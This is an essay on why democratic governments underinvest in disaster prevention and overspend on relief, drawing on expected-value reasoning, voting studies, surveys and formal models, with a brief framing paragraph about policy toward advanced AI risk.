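# Why Democracies Overreact to Disasters and Underinvest in Preventing Them, and What This Implies for AI Risk

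## Prevention, relief and what counts as overreaction

Democratic governments often spend little on preventing a disaster and a great deal once one has happened. People who study this pattern usually criticise governments for doing too little beforehand, such as leaving a levee low or letting a stockpile of masks run down, and too much afterwards, through hurried laws or spending out of all proportion to the risk. Political scientists, economists and psychologists disagree about how much of the pattern is a mistake. A sudden rise in spending after a flood might be panic, or the government might finally be spending what it should have been spending all along.

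The same question arises for advanced AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems and the more capable ones developers expect to follow. Some researchers and officials think such systems could cause very great harm, though no AI catastrophe has happened yet. If governments mostly act after disasters, they could act on AI too late, or rush through poor rules after a first serious accident. How far AI resembles floods and epidemics is a separate question, and it is hard to address without first defining "too little" and "too much".

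### A levee and a rebuilding grant

Prevention is public action before a disaster to make it less likely or less harmful, such as building a levee, or setting up a flood warning system and training people to respond to it. Relief is public spending after a disaster to help victims and rebuild, such as paying householders to repair their flooded homes. *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short 2024) makes the same distinction, counting mitigation (such as levees) and preparedness (such as warnings and training) as prevention, and recovery and rebuilding as relief. A single grant can be both if it helps a family whose home has flooded rebuild on higher ground.

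Estimates of US federal spending on relief range from two to fifteen times the amount that goes to prevention, according to the research that Gilens and colleagues review. They also cite an estimate, from Healy and Malhotra's 2009 study of disaster spending and elections, that each dollar of prevention reduces future damage by about fifteen dollars. Political scientists have often explained the imbalance by citing a finding that voters reward relief and ignore prevention, but Gilens and colleagues dispute that finding.

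A recent court case shows how prevention and relief can compete for the same money. In 2025 the US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) cancelled a grant programme for projects such as floodwalls, levees and earthquake retrofits and redirected the money to post-disaster relief (Bloomberg Government, *FEMA's Gutting of Disaster Mitigation Program Ruled Unlawful*). A group of states sued, citing a National Institute of Building Sciences study that estimated savings of roughly $6 for every dollar spent. In December 2025 a federal judge ruled the cancellation unlawful, although the ruling does not oblige FEMA to award any particular grant (Congressional Research Service, *FEMA's Building Resilient Infrastructure and Communities (BRIC)*). FEMA reopened applications in March 2026 with $1 billion on offer (Aoun Angueira, 2026, *FEMA complies with court order to resume major disaster preparedness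 grant program*).

Figures like these suggest, but do not quite prove, underinvestment, which means spending less on prevention than the expected losses it would avert. A government could spend ten times as much on relief as on prevention and still be spending the right amount on each, if no affordable levee would stop the remaining disasters. The savings of six or fifteen dollars per dollar spent on prevention are better evidence, but they are averages, and the next levee may protect less than the last one. To know whether a government is underinvesting, one has to look at the measures it has turned down.

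### The expected-value test

Suppose a hazard has a 1% chance each year of causing a $100 billion loss. The expected loss, meaning the average over many years, is 1% of $100 billion, or $1 billion a year. A measure that halves the chance also halves the expected loss, so it is worth up to $500 million a year. More generally, a measure that lowers the yearly chance of a disaster from *p* to *q* is worth up to (*p* − *q*) × *L* a year, where *L* is the loss the disaster would cause.

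A government overreacts when it spends more on a measure than the expected harm the measure averts, judged by what people could know at the time. It underinvests when it declines a measure that would cost less than the expected harm it would avert. Suppose a levee would halve the chance of a flood, averting expected harm worth more than $200 million but less than $2 billion a year. The government is underinvesting if it declines to build the levee for $200 million a year, and overreacting if it pays $2 billion a year for the same protection. Because the test applies to one measure at a time, a government can do both over the same hazard, such as by spending far too much to protect one stretch of river while leaving a cheap repair upstream undone.

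American courts use much the same calculation. In a 1947 case, Judge Learned Hand wrote that liability for an accident depends on whether the burden of a precaution is less than the probability of the injury multiplied by its size. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, describe this as the fundamental account of reasonable care in American textbooks on negligence. Analysts of security spending often use break-even analysis, reversing the calculation to find how many attacks a measure would have to stop to pay for itself.

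The calculation should include harms that don't appear in the government's budget, such as the harm to pupils when schools close, which adds little to public spending. Protection is also worth more than the expected loss to someone who could not absorb that loss. According to *Learning about an Infrequent Event* (Gallagher, 2013), most American homeowners with flood insurance pay 30 to 40% more than their expected damage, yet millions buy it. A government facing a loss from which its country might never recover has a similar reason to pay extra. How much extra is debatable, and unless officials commit to a figure beforehand, they can use this reasoning to justify almost any programme.

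### Why concern should rise after a disaster

In practice nobody knows the yearly chance exactly, and a disaster is evidence about it. Suppose officials know that a hazard strikes in either 1% or 10% of years, and they think the lower rate is 90% likely. Their expected yearly chance is then 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 10%, or 1.9%.

Suppose the hazard strikes in the first year. A strike is ten times as likely under the higher rate, so the odds of the lower rate against the higher move from 90:10 to 90:100, and the higher rate now has a probability of 100/190, or about 53%. The expected yearly chance becomes 0.474 × 1% + 0.526 × 10%, or about 5.7%. This is about three times what it was a year earlier, so officials are right to be three times as worried. Statisticians call this Bayesian updating. If the disaster again costs $100 billion, the sums are as follows.

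| What officials have seen | Probability of the higher rate | Expected yearly chance | Yearly worth of halving the chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 10% | 1.9% | $950 million |
| One quiet year | 9% | 1.8% | $910 million |
| One year, with a strike | 53% | 5.7% | $2.9 billion |
| A strike, then ten quiet years | 30% | 3.7% | $1.8 billion |

Suppose a measure would halve the chance of a strike for $2 billion a year. Before a strike, it costs about twice what it is worth. Afterward, it is worth more than it costs, because the strike raises the estimated chance of another, even though the hazard itself has not changed. A government that refuses the measure one year and buys it the next is therefore not panicking, though it may look that way. If the government paid $10 billion a year for it, the evidence would justify no more than $2.9 billion of that, and the rest would be overreaction.

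A quiet year is also evidence, but weak evidence. In this example, the estimate takes about 24 quiet years after the strike to fall back to 1.9%, so a government that loses interest after five years is underreacting.

One disaster should raise people's estimate of a risk much more when the hazard is new to them than when it is familiar. In the standard formula Gallagher uses, the expected yearly chance of a flood after *t* years with *S* floods is (*S* + α) / (*t* + α + β), where α and β represent what a person believed before the record began. With α = 1 and β = 9, a person starts out expecting a flood in 10% of years. A flood in the first year raises the estimate to 2/11, about 18%. After fifty years with five floods, the estimate is still 10%, and a flood the next year raises it only to 7/61, about 11.5%.

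Gallagher compared this standard with what American homeowners do, using records of 643 large floods and about 27 million yearly insurance policies. The federal government sets the premiums, and they hardly change after a flood, so a rise in purchases suggests that people's beliefs have changed. In flooded communities, insurance take-up rose at once and peaked at 9% above its earlier level. It then declined, and after nine years Gallagher could no longer detect any effect. People who took account of the whole flood record would have reacted less at first and calmed down more slowly. Households in communities that had stayed dry but received the same local television news also bought more insurance, with an increase about a third as large. They did so whether or not the flooded area had a flood history like their own, which is hard to reconcile with careful learning.

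Part of this pattern may reflect limited information rather than poor reasoning. On average 5.5% of residents move between counties each year, and Gallagher shows that the spike and the decline could both appear if people know only about the floods since they arrived. An increase in insurance that is too large for the evidence also doesn't always leave people with too much of it. The prevailing view among economists is that Americans buy too little flood insurance to begin with, so a flood may frighten them into buying closer to a sensible amount. Gallagher notes that some researchers describe the whole finding as underreaction before a disaster instead of overreaction after it.

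Petkov and Ortega (2025), in *Learning from experience*, found that after one large storm, take-up of flood insurance rose both inside the official flood zone and in the areas around it. The increase disappeared after three years inside the zone but lasted outside it. This difference looks more like real learning, because people outside the zone faced a substantial risk that the official map did not show, and so had more to learn.

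### Judging a response afterwards

*Policy overreaction* (2012), by the political scientist Moshe Maor, argued that research on policy failure had neglected policies that do too much or come too soon. Drawing on the psychology of overconfidence, Maor sorted overreactions by whether a good or a bad event set them off, and by whether officials overestimated the information they had or estimated it accurately. Officials can therefore overreact even when they have the facts right. His 2014 article *Policy persistence, risk estimation and policy underreaction* treats the opposite failure, a response to increased risk that is slow, insufficient or absent. His later summary, *Understanding policy over- and underreactions in times of crisis*, defines both by their costs and benefits. An overreaction imposes costs without offsetting benefits, and an underreaction produces a smaller net benefit than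 some alternative would have.

Both definitions require a comparison with something that did not happen. If the town builds its levee and no flood comes, the dry years alone don't show whether the money was well spent. *Strategic Policy Overreaction as a Risky Policy Investment* adds that the costs and benefits may be objective or only perceived, so overreaction is both a fact and a matter of interpretation. Four days after Hurricane Irene struck the United States in 2011, some people thought the government had overreacted and others thought it had done too little. Their views probably depended a good deal on how much damage they had suffered, according to WEKU's *To Dodge Blame, Officials Prepare Public For Worst* (2011). People naturally judge a response by its outcome in this way, but the expected-value test applies to the decision itself.

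In many countries, courts may judge defendants only by what they could reasonably have known when they acted, as the review *Hindsight Bias* (2012) explains. People find this very hard. Kamin and Rachlinski played 76 Stanford students a recorded hearing about a drawbridge. A city could pay an operator $100,000 a year to prevent a flood that would cost $1 million, so the operator was worth hiring if the yearly chance of a flood was above 10%. Of the students who heard the case before any flood, 24% would have hired the operator. Others heard nearly identical evidence as a trial after a flood, with instructions to consider only what the city knew beforehand, and 57% of them held that the city should have hired one. A further warning from the judge about hindsight made no real difference.

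The sample was small, and a trial, unlike a planning meeting, invites blame. More importantly here, Kamin and Rachlinski suggest that the students who decided beforehand may have been the ones who were wrong, because people may underestimate the likelihood of things that have not happened yet. The gap between 24% and 57% shows how far judgements move once the outcome is known, but not which group was closer to the truth.

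Hindsight also changes what people remember wanting. Herz, Kistler and colleagues (2022), in *Hindsight Bias and Trust in Government*, asked Americans on 15 March 2020, when COVID-19 had killed 68 people in the country, which restrictions they favoured. A month later, with more than 28,000 dead, they asked the same people to recall their answers and paid 25 cents for each correct one. On average, people remembered favouring stricter rules than they actually had. The researchers changed the size of this error by randomly varying the order of the questions, and found that a larger error lowered trust in the government. Officials who had done exactly what these citizens wanted in March would still have lost some of their trust.

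Official and academic reviews can also focus on underreaction. Bavli, Sutton and colleagues (2026), in *Incomplete assessments*, applied Maor's framework to major reviews of the COVID-19 response in two medical journals and found that the reviewers had looked almost entirely for underreaction. In 25 articles in *The BMJ*, references to the harms of the restrictions made up less than 1% of the text, and none of the articles weighed harms against benefits. These reviews were therefore unlikely to find an overreaction if there was one, though this does not show that the restrictions did more harm than good.

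Maor has since argued that governments sometimes choose a disproportionate response deliberately. One example is the promise by Mario Draghi, then head of the European Central Bank, to do "whatever it takes" to preserve the euro. Maor counts the promise, which was large by design, as a success. By the expected-value test it may not have been an overreaction at all, since a promise large enough to stop a panic also prevents the damage the panic would have done. Other deliberate choices have more to do with the leader's own position. Maor (2021) argues in *Deliberate disproportionate policy response* that intentional overreactions and underreactions come largely from leaders who are vulnerable to voters.

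## What voters reward

Voters often judge a government by what has happened under it rather than by what it promises, which political scientists call retrospective voting. Flood victims can see the money a government sends them, but people whose homes stayed dry because the government built a levee may not notice that it helped them. The best-known evidence that this difference affects elections comes from the United States. Researchers disagree about whether that evidence shows what voters want or only what they know.

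### Disaster spending and presidential votes

*Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compares federal disaster spending with presidential election results in about 3,100 US counties from 1988 to 2004. It divides federal programmes into relief, such as payments to farmers for lost crops, and prevention (which it calls "preparedness"), such as flood control, firefighter training and planning for earthquakes. From 1985 to 2004, the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on prevention, in 2008 prices. Natural disasters did about $16.5 billion of damage a year to property and crops over the same period.

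The gap between relief and prevention spending widened over time. Relief spending rose from $5 per person in the three years before the 1988 election to $68 in the three years before the 2004 election. Prevention spending fell from $1.41 to $0.53 per person, excluding a large grant programme for fire departments that had more to do with terrorism. FEMA officials told Healy and Malhotra that the reasons were partly political. After the Loma Prieta earthquake of 1989 and Hurricane Andrew in 1992, critics had attacked the government mainly for failing to help victims.

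Comparing counties that received a lot of money with counties that received little would be misleading, since they differ in many other ways. Healy and Malhotra therefore estimated an equation of this form:

*incumbent party's vote* = county effect + year effect + *b*₁ × *damage* + *b*₂ × *relief* + *b*₃ × *prevention* + *b*₄ × *previous vote*

The county effect accounts for whatever stays the same about a county, such as lying on a hurricane coast, and the year effect for whatever moved the whole country in one election, such as a recession. With both included, the equation measures whether the president's party did better than usual in a county when that county had received more money than usual. Including damage separates the effect of the storm from that of the money that followed it. Spending enters as the logarithm of dollars per person plus one, so a rise from $1 to $10 counts for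 much more than a rise from $101 to $110.

The estimate of *b*₂ was 0.454, so raising relief from $1 to $10 per person adds 0.454 × (ln 11 − ln 2), or about 0.77 percentage points, to the incumbent party's vote in the county. At that rate, one extra vote costs about $27,000 in relief. The estimate of *b*₃ was −0.136, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Its standard error implies that the same rise in prevention spending would change the vote by between −0.6 and +0.1 points. That range allows for a small reward for prevention, but not one close to the reward for relief.

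The 0.77 points may overstate voters' gratitude for relief, because governments do not hand it out at random. A county received 1.8% more relief for each extra percentage point it had given the president's party at the previous election. Healy and Malhotra controlled for the previous vote, and got similar results when they matched counties by another method. But if officials sent money to places where they already expected to gain votes, the party would have gained some of those votes without the relief. Relief also doesn't always win votes. The federal government paid more than $94.8 billion to the Gulf Coast after Hurricane Katrina in 2005, but the president's party lost heavily in 2006 and 2008. Healy and Malhotra suggest that voters remembered the mishandled rescue better than the generous payments, though many other issues also affected both elections.

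### What a dollar of prevention saves

Voters would be right to ignore prevention if it did little good. To estimate its value, Healy and Malhotra compared the damage in each county with the prevention money it had received over the previous two election cycles, again controlling for county and year effects. A 1% increase in prevention spending was associated with 0.105% less damage in the following cycle.

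- Prevention spending over two cycles averaged $670 million, so 1% of it is $6.7 million.
- Damage averaged $47.0 billion per cycle, so 0.105% of it is $49.4 million.
- Dividing $49.4 million by $6.7 million gives $7.37 saved for each extra dollar.

These are the savings in one four-year cycle, but a levee lasts longer than that. Healy and Malhotra assumed an interest rate of 4% a year and that prevention projects lose 6% of their value a year through wear. Over four years, these combine to a factor of 1.17 × 1.26, or about 1.47, so each cycle's savings are worth about two-thirds of the previous cycle's. Healy and Malhotra also discounted the first cycle, so its savings are about $5.00, followed by $3.39, $2.30 and so on. The total is a little over $15, which is the source of the widely quoted figure.

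The figure is imprecise. The standard error on the 0.105% implies a 95% range of roughly $1.60 to $13 for savings in a single cycle, and about $3 to $28 for all future years. Other estimates are mostly lower. The states that sued over FEMA's cancelled grants relied on a figure of $6, and Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026) cites $13 from the US Chamber of Commerce.

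Healy and Malhotra also warn that $15 is an average return. A government is likely to pay for its most urgent projects first, so the next one will probably save less. They do not claim to know the right balance between prevention and relief, but they illustrate the possible gain with the 2000 election cycle, when the government spent $34.50 per person on relief and $1.59 on prevention. Another $1 per person for prevention would have cost $291 million and, at the average return, produced a net gain of about $4 billion. If the average is right, the extra spending would still pay for itself even if its return were 90% lower.

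### Why relief might win votes when prevention does not

Healy and Malhotra considered several explanations for why voters reward relief more than prevention. Relief mostly goes to particular people as money, while prevention protects everyone in an area, and voters may care more about what they personally receive. They may not notice prevention, especially if journalists cover rescues and ignore drainage works. A levee may not prevent a flood until after the president who paid for it has left office, and nobody can observe the flood that would have happened without it. Voters may also place little value on benefits that arrive years later.

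Voters did not reward even the prevention projects that a president both started and finished, which suggests that the delay in claiming credit is not the obstacle. These projects made up about 45% of prevention spending and reduced damage about as well as the rest. Voters also responded no more to large projects than to small ones, which is some evidence against the idea that they overlook only the small ones. Healy and Malhotra had no measure of news coverage, so they could not test how much voters had heard about the projects.

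The study tested for short-sightedness by looking only at money spent in the year before an election. The effects were about the same size as those of spending over three years, so voters did not seem to favour the most recent spending. But a voter who remembers all three years of spending may still care little about a flood that might come in 2040, and the test cannot detect that kind of short-sightedness. The study also did not separately test whether voters struggle to imagine a flood that did not happen.

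How people received the money mattered most. Relief paid directly to individuals (including small businesses, in Healy and Malhotra's classification) won votes for the incumbent party. Relief spent on shared needs, such as clearing debris, had no detectable effect. Voters may therefore have been rewarding a payment more than a policy of helping after disasters. It is unclear whether they would also reward a direct payment for prevention, such as a grant to strengthen their own roof, because only 0.4% of prevention money went to individuals, which is too little for a useful estimate.

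### What Americans tell researchers they want

Healy and Malhotra concluded from these results that "voters seem interested only in the cure". Gilens and colleagues object that Healy and Malhotra measured votes and never asked anyone what they wanted. Gilens and colleagues surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021, when COVID-19 was still prominent in the news, and another 2,104 in 2023, when it no longer was. The respondents came from a commercial survey panel and were not a random sample, so the researchers weighted the answers to make the sample resemble the population.

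In 2021, 69% of respondents wanted the government to put prevention before relief, 20% wanted the reverse, and the rest chose "other". Majorities of Republicans, Trump voters and people who distrusted the federal government all put prevention first. In 2023 the share who did so was about 5 points lower, and the preference held for both natural disasters and epidemics. The preference for prevention was weaker when the question was about spending more. When Gilens and colleagues reminded people that taxes might rise, average support for more prevention spending was only 4 points higher than for more relief spending, on a scale from 0 to 100.

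People sometimes agree with whatever a survey presents, so Gilens and colleagues checked whether respondents already favored prevention. Before mentioning prevention or relief, they asked people to write down their thoughts about disaster spending. About 30% brought up prevention and 33% brought up relief. Those who had mentioned prevention were more likely to put it first later.

They also tried to change people's views with arguments. Every respondent rated nine reasons for putting prevention first and ten for putting relief first, in random order. One reason for relief was that officials can more easily misspend prevention money, a worry that also appears in models with rational voters, such as the one in *Preventing Prevention* (Gailmard and Patty, 2019). Half the respondents gave their view on prevention after reading only the reasons for it, and half after reading both sets. The same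 was true for relief.

| Average agreement, on a scale from 0 to 1 | After reasons for it only | After reasons on both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Put prevention first | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Put relief first | 0.61 | 0.55 |

Counterarguments lowered support for each by a similar amount, and prevention kept most of its lead. One argument for prevention was the estimate that $1 spent on it saves $15, which respondents rated among the most persuasive. The figures in the table therefore come from people who had just read an estimate that few voters are likely to know. The 69% came from earlier in the survey, before respondents had read any arguments.

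In the test closest to an election, Gilens and colleagues asked respondents about an imaginary governor seeking a second term. They told some respondents to suppose they had voted for this governor last time and others to suppose they had not. Each person then considered four versions of the governor: one who had increased spending on prevention, one who had not, one who had increased spending on relief and one who had not. Each description mentioned only one kind of spending. The governors who increased spending had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for it. Increasing prevention spending helped the governor 3.3 times as much as increasing relief spending. The share of people who would "definitely" vote for the governor rose by 9.9 points for prevention and 1.5 points for relief.

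*Prevention or relief* (2026), a newer experiment published in the journal *Disasters*, found similar results. Americans read about a fictional town at risk of flooding and rated a policy for it. They did not support relief more than prevention. When the townspeople were uncooperative with the government, participants preferred prevention, because they became less willing to pay for relief while their support for prevention did not change.

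### Whether people would pay for it

Respondents were judging hypothetical governors and taxes, so their answers cost them no money. Readers of a blog post about an early version of the research, *Experts and the politics of disaster prevention*, raised this concern, and one pointed to weak public support for measures on climate change and public health. Gilens and colleagues respond with evidence from real votes on public money. They searched a national database of state ballot measures from 1990 to 2022 and found 12 devoted to natural disasters, excluding broader public works packages. State legislatures had put 11 of these to voters at general elections, and voters approved nine (82%), compared with 75% of all such proposals between 1990 and 2016.

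Voters approved some large sums, including about $800 million for flood projects in Texas in 2019 and $400 million for dams and flood control in New Jersey in 2003. But there were only 11 proposals, so one more defeat would have lowered the pass rate to 73%. The list also includes a 2020 Louisiana amendment that let the state use its reserve fund for the costs of federally declared disasters, which looks closer to relief than to prevention. The results are good evidence that voters will often pay for prevention when asked directly, but they are too few to show that prevention is unusually popular.

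A recent disaster also helps such measures pass. The largest of these measures was California's Proposition 1E in 2006, which raised about $4 billion for levees and other flood control. Experts had warned about the Central Valley's levees before Hurricane Katrina, but Healy and Malhotra note that large-scale action came only afterwards, and supporters cited the hurricane in their ballot argument. The measure passed with 64% of the vote and won 67% in Los Angeles County. Most of the money would bring no direct benefit there, so these voters were willing to pay for other people's protection.

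In *Ready When the Big One Comes*, Bechtel and Mannino (2021) asked 2,618 Americans to divide $100 million between disaster preparation and relief. Among those given no extra information, the median share for preparation was 48%. Bechtel and Mannino interpret this as a slight public preference for relief that helps explain why governments underprepare. Gilens and colleagues interpret it as strong support for prevention, because the government spends a much smaller share on it. Prevention received about 6% of federal disaster spending, according to Healy and Malhotra.

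The wording of the questions may explain some of the gap between 48% and 69%. Gilens and colleagues defined prevention as spending ahead "to prevent a future disaster", which suggests that the disaster will not happen, although much real prevention only limits the damage. The phrase "preparing for disasters" implies less. Also, someone who would give prevention $51 million out of $100 million could reasonably say that it should come first. Both surveys suggest that the public wants a far larger share for prevention than it gets, but neither shows that people would give up relief.

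### What experience and information change

Bechtel and Mannino found no consistent sign that people who had lived through a disaster wanted more prevention. Neither people's own accounts of what had happened to them nor county records of injuries and economic damage predicted support for it. Gilens and colleagues found that people who had suffered in a disaster, or whose friends or relatives had, wanted somewhat more spending on both prevention and relief, but were no more likely to put prevention first. People may learn from a flood that floods are dangerous without learning what would have reduced the damage. WashU's *Preparation versus relief* (2021) raises the possibility that living through a disaster even strengthens people's faith in relief, since relief is the response they most often see.

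Patience better predicted support for preparation. The most patient third of respondents gave about $2 million more of the $100 million to preparation than the least patient third, and were also more willing to build a dam. The differences are small, but they suggest that some voters do discount future benefits, a tendency that Healy and Malhotra's test of short-sightedness could not detect.

Information changed people's choices more than experience did. Bechtel and Mannino told one randomly chosen group that better preparation could have cut the cost of Katrina from $100 billion to $7 billion. That group gave preparation about $5 million more than the $44 million average among people who received no such information. Reading about the kinds of relief a government can provide had no effect on another group. Bechtel and Mannino infer that people already have relief in mind when they think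 about disasters, while the benefits of preparation are new to them. Yet even the dramatic claim about Katrina shifted only about a twentieth of the budget.

People also responded only weakly to the price. In a second experiment, Bechtel and Mannino described a dam that would reduce damage by $20 million on a river that flooded about once every ten years. Different respondents read that it would cost $2 million, $8 million or $14 million. If the dam saved that much in each flood, it would prevent an expected $2 million of damage a year. Ignoring interest, it would pay for itself in about one year at the lowest price and about seven at the highest. Average support fell only from 68 out of 100 at $2 million to 63 at $14 million. This is encouraging for anyone worried about underinvestment, but it also suggests that voters may not object much when a government pays too much for protection.

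### How support and missing rewards can coexist

People can want prevention without rewarding politicians for it. To reward it at the polls, voters have to learn that the government has spent money on prevention, credit the party in office, and care enough for it to affect their vote. The survey on governors gave respondents information about the spending and who was responsible for it, and little else to think about. In a real presidential election, voters have to find this out for themselves while also thinking about the economy, the candidates and other issues.

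Suppose that 1% of voters in a county hear that the president's party paid for a new floodwall, and that this makes them 10 percentage points more likely to vote for the party, about the same as the increase in "definite" votes for the imaginary governor. The party would gain only 0.1 percentage points in the county, too little for Healy and Malhotra to have distinguished from zero. So voters could strongly prefer prevention without visibly rewarding it in elections. But none of these studies measured how many voters know about prevention spending, so ignorance is a plausible explanation, not an established one.

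Gilens and colleagues argue that voters hear more about relief because it follows a newsworthy event. But news coverage alone doesn't explain why relief spent on shared needs won no votes, since voters would also hear about work such as clearing debris after a hurricane. People who receive a cheque know about it whether or not they read the news. This could also explain why relief helped the imaginary governor so little, since no one in the survey had received any money.

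Some evidence suggests that voters do respond to prevention they can see. In the late 1990s, FEMA's Project Impact gave grants of $500,000 or $1 million to 57 communities and involved local businesses and residents in preparing for disasters. Healy and Malhotra report that between the 1996 and 2000 elections, the Democrats' vote share changed by 1.9 points more in their favour in these communities than elsewhere. They call this only suggestive, because the chosen communities may have differed in other ways. Gilens and colleagues cite a survey from a large American city that had flooded badly shortly before a mayoral election. Most residents had a view on whether government policies had left their neighbourhood better or worse prepared, and those views were associated with opposition to the mayor. In this case the flood had already tested the preparations, but decades may pass before a disaster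 tests a successful programme.

Politicians may also misread the public. Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor (2022) surveyed state legislators and the public for *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness*. The public was as interested in preparedness as in relief. According to Gilens and colleagues, people who had learned what their state spent and how much damage past disasters had done thought it should spend about six times as much on preparedness and six times as much on relief. The legislators were open to spending more on preparedness, but said they would respond less to attentive voters' wishes on preparedness than on relief. According to the 2035 Initiative's policy brief on the research, *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, legislators typically assume that the public cares more about help after a disaster.

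These legislators can be wrong about what voters want and still be right about what wins votes. If few people notice prevention, a legislator who funds it quietly gains nothing. A legislator who then concludes that voters don't care has little reason to publicise the next project, so it goes unnoticed too. In Georgia Tech's account, Nicholas Short, one of the researchers behind the 2021 and 2023 surveys, tells officials that a backlash is unlikely if the spending is not wasteful, both parties support it and officials explain the losses it would avoid. The surveys and ballot results reasonably support that advice, but they do not show that officials who follow it will win more votes than those who wait for a flood and then send relief payments.

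## Why officials hold back even when voters want protection

Surveys suggest that most voters want prevention, but voters have to work out which officials are providing it. They can't inspect a river's flood records or sit in on intelligence briefings, and officials seeking re-election know this. Political scientists and economists study the problem with formal models, where they make assumptions about what each person wants and knows, then deduce what each would sensibly do. In several of these models, governments neglect prevention even though nobody is foolish or indifferent.

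### Why voters might distrust a levee

Gailmard and Patty built their model around politicians' hidden motives. The incumbent knows how likely a disaster is and whether he or she is corrupt, but voters know neither. A corrupt politician in this model can profit privately from prevention spending, and so will spend even when the public gains nothing (Hartmann 2023, *Do Voters Prefer Relief over Preparedness?*).

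1. The incumbent, knowing the risk, decides how much to spend on prevention.
2. A disaster happens or does not. If it does, the incumbent provides relief.
3. Voters, who have seen the prevention, any disaster and any relief, re-elect the incumbent or choose a challenger.

Voters who want protection can still have reason to replace a mayor who provides it. Suppose that 20% of towns need a levee and 10% of mayors are corrupt. Honest mayors build only where the town needs a levee, and corrupt mayors build everywhere. Among 100 towns, corrupt mayors build 10 levees and honest mayors build 18. If a voter sees a new levee but doesn't know whether the town needed it, the chance that the mayor is corrupt is 10 in 28, or about 36%. The challenger's chance is only 10%, so the voter does better to replace the mayor. A mayor who builds nothing must be honest, so the voter does better to reelect that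 mayor.

Honest mayors can foresee this, so if they care enough about keeping their jobs, they will leave the levee unbuilt even where the river is dangerous. Corrupt mayors will do the same if they value office more than the money they could make from the contract. No mayor builds, and voters have no reason to prefer a challenger, even though they know that a fifth of towns lack a levee they need. A mayor who did build one would look corrupt and lose. Gailmard and Patty reach the same result more generally: voters are certain that incumbents spend too little on prevention, but re-elect them at very high rates and would punish any who spent more.

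Voters can't easily solve this problem by promising to re-elect mayors who build. Corrupt mayors would then build everywhere, and on election day voters would again want to replace anyone who looked corrupt. Relief arouses less suspicion in this model because everyone can see the flood and knows that the victims need money.

Hartmann tested part of this reasoning in southern Malawi, where the wet season brings severe floods almost every year. Participants imagined a flood and chose between two candidates for parliament, repeating the exercise six times with different candidates. Hartmann randomly varied whether each candidate had worked on preparedness and relief, and whether those efforts had succeeded. Participants rewarded efforts at relief more than efforts at preparedness, but they valued successful preparedness about as much as successful relief. They became more willing to reward preparedness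 after repeatedly seeing it work. They seem to have cared about preparedness about as much as relief, but doubted that it would succeed.

Hartmann found no evidence that corruption caused these doubts. But participants in the experiment were told how corrupt the candidates were, and people in the region largely know whether it will flood, so the two uncertainties in Gailmard and Patty's model were mostly absent. Relief in Malawi is also open to suspicion, since Hartmann cites interviews in which local officials and aid workers described politicians using it to buy votes.

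An experiment described in UConn Today's *When it Comes to Disaster Prevention Policies, Who Can We Trust?* comes closer to the model. Leaders could exaggerate the cost of prevention, and in some versions they stood to profit if citizens contributed too much. In those versions, citizens trusted leaders less and contributed less. This supports the idea that suspicion can reduce prevention, but it doesn't show how much real-world underinvestment suspicion causes. In the American surveys, even people who distrusted the federal government put prevention first.

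### Visible and invisible protection

Officials can also spend badly because voters see some measures and not others. *Politics and the Suboptimal Provision of Counterterror* (Bueno de Mesquita, 2007) models a government that faces both voters and a terrorist organisation. The government can fund measures that voters observe and that work against one tactic, such as metal detectors against hijackings, and general measures that voters cannot observe, such as placing informers in a terrorist group. When its priorities differ from the voters', it has a reason to favour the measures they can see. Metal detectors provide less safety than they appear to, however, because terrorists who find hijacking harder may bomb a railway station instead.

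Suppose an official has $100 million to spend before the next election. There is a 4% chance of a terrorist attack in that time, and an attack would cost $20 billion. Guards at railway stations would cut the chance to 3%, while secret intelligence work would cut it to 2%. The official has a 50% chance of re-election if no attack happens and a 20% chance if one does. Voters find the guards reassuring, which adds 3 percentage points to the official's chance of re-election if there is no attack.

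| | Chance of attack | Expected harm averted | Chance of re-election |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither measure | 4% | None | 48.8% |
| Station guards | 3% | $200 million | 52.0% |
| Intelligence work | 2% | $400 million | 49.4% |

The official's chance of staying in office is 0.97 × 53% + 0.03 × 20%, or 52.0%, with guards and 0.98 × 50% + 0.02 × 20%, or 49.4%, with intelligence work. An official who wants to stay in office therefore chooses the guards, even though intelligence work averts twice as much harm for the same money. This would be true even if reassuring voters added only about a third of a point instead of 3, because an attack is so unlikely that halving its chance hardly affects the official's prospects.

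*Hoping for the best, unprepared for the worst* (Fox and Van Weelden, 2015) models a policymaker whose actions and ability the public can't see, so people judge ability only by outcomes. In this model, if a crisis is rare enough, the policymaker neglects it and works on things that will make life better if it never comes, even when the crisis would be catastrophic and the public would want protection.

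The official with $100 million has much the same problem. If guards always cut the chance of an attack by a quarter and intelligence work always halved it, the official would prefer intelligence work only if the original chance were above about 31%. The size of the loss doesn't affect this choice. If the attack would cost $200 billion instead of $20 billion, intelligence work would avert $4 billion of expected harm, but the official could still lose only one election. Elections therefore give officials especially weak reasons to prevent disasters that are very rare and very large. An official may still choose intelligence work if they care about the public for its own sake or expect voters to punish a larger disaster more heavily.

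Voters may not solve the problem by caring more about safety. *Terrorism Prevention and Electoral Accountability*, a 2009 working paper, describes a government, a voter and a minority community that all want to prevent terrorism and all have the same information. When the voter cares more, the government steps up the measures it directly controls. The minority community then cooperates less, and the country may end up less secure. Here the government would do better if it could commit in advance to holding back, but an approaching election makes that hard.

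Governments can still prepare despite these incentives. Bussell (2025) argues in *Shocks and Politics* that they do prepare for natural hazards when ruling elites have a motive to and the state can carry out their plans.

### What votes after a disaster reveal

Voters may also blame officials for bad luck. The political scientists Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels called this "blind retrospection" in a 2004 working paper on drought, flu and shark attacks. They and others had found that incumbents lose votes after misfortunes they could not control. Achen and Bartels later wrote that voters' ability or inclination to judge credit and blame sensibly is "highly circumscribed". If they are right, an official who prepares well for a drought cannot rely on voters to tell good preparation from bad.

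Ashworth, Bueno de Mesquita and Friedenberg (2018), in *Learning about Voter Rationality*, accept the finding that incumbents lose votes because of disasters, but argue that this could happen even if voters are rational. Politicians do not control hurricanes, but the damage depends partly on how well the government has maintained its infrastructure and prepared for emergencies. Voters can therefore learn something about the incumbent from a hurricane that they could not have learned in calm weather.

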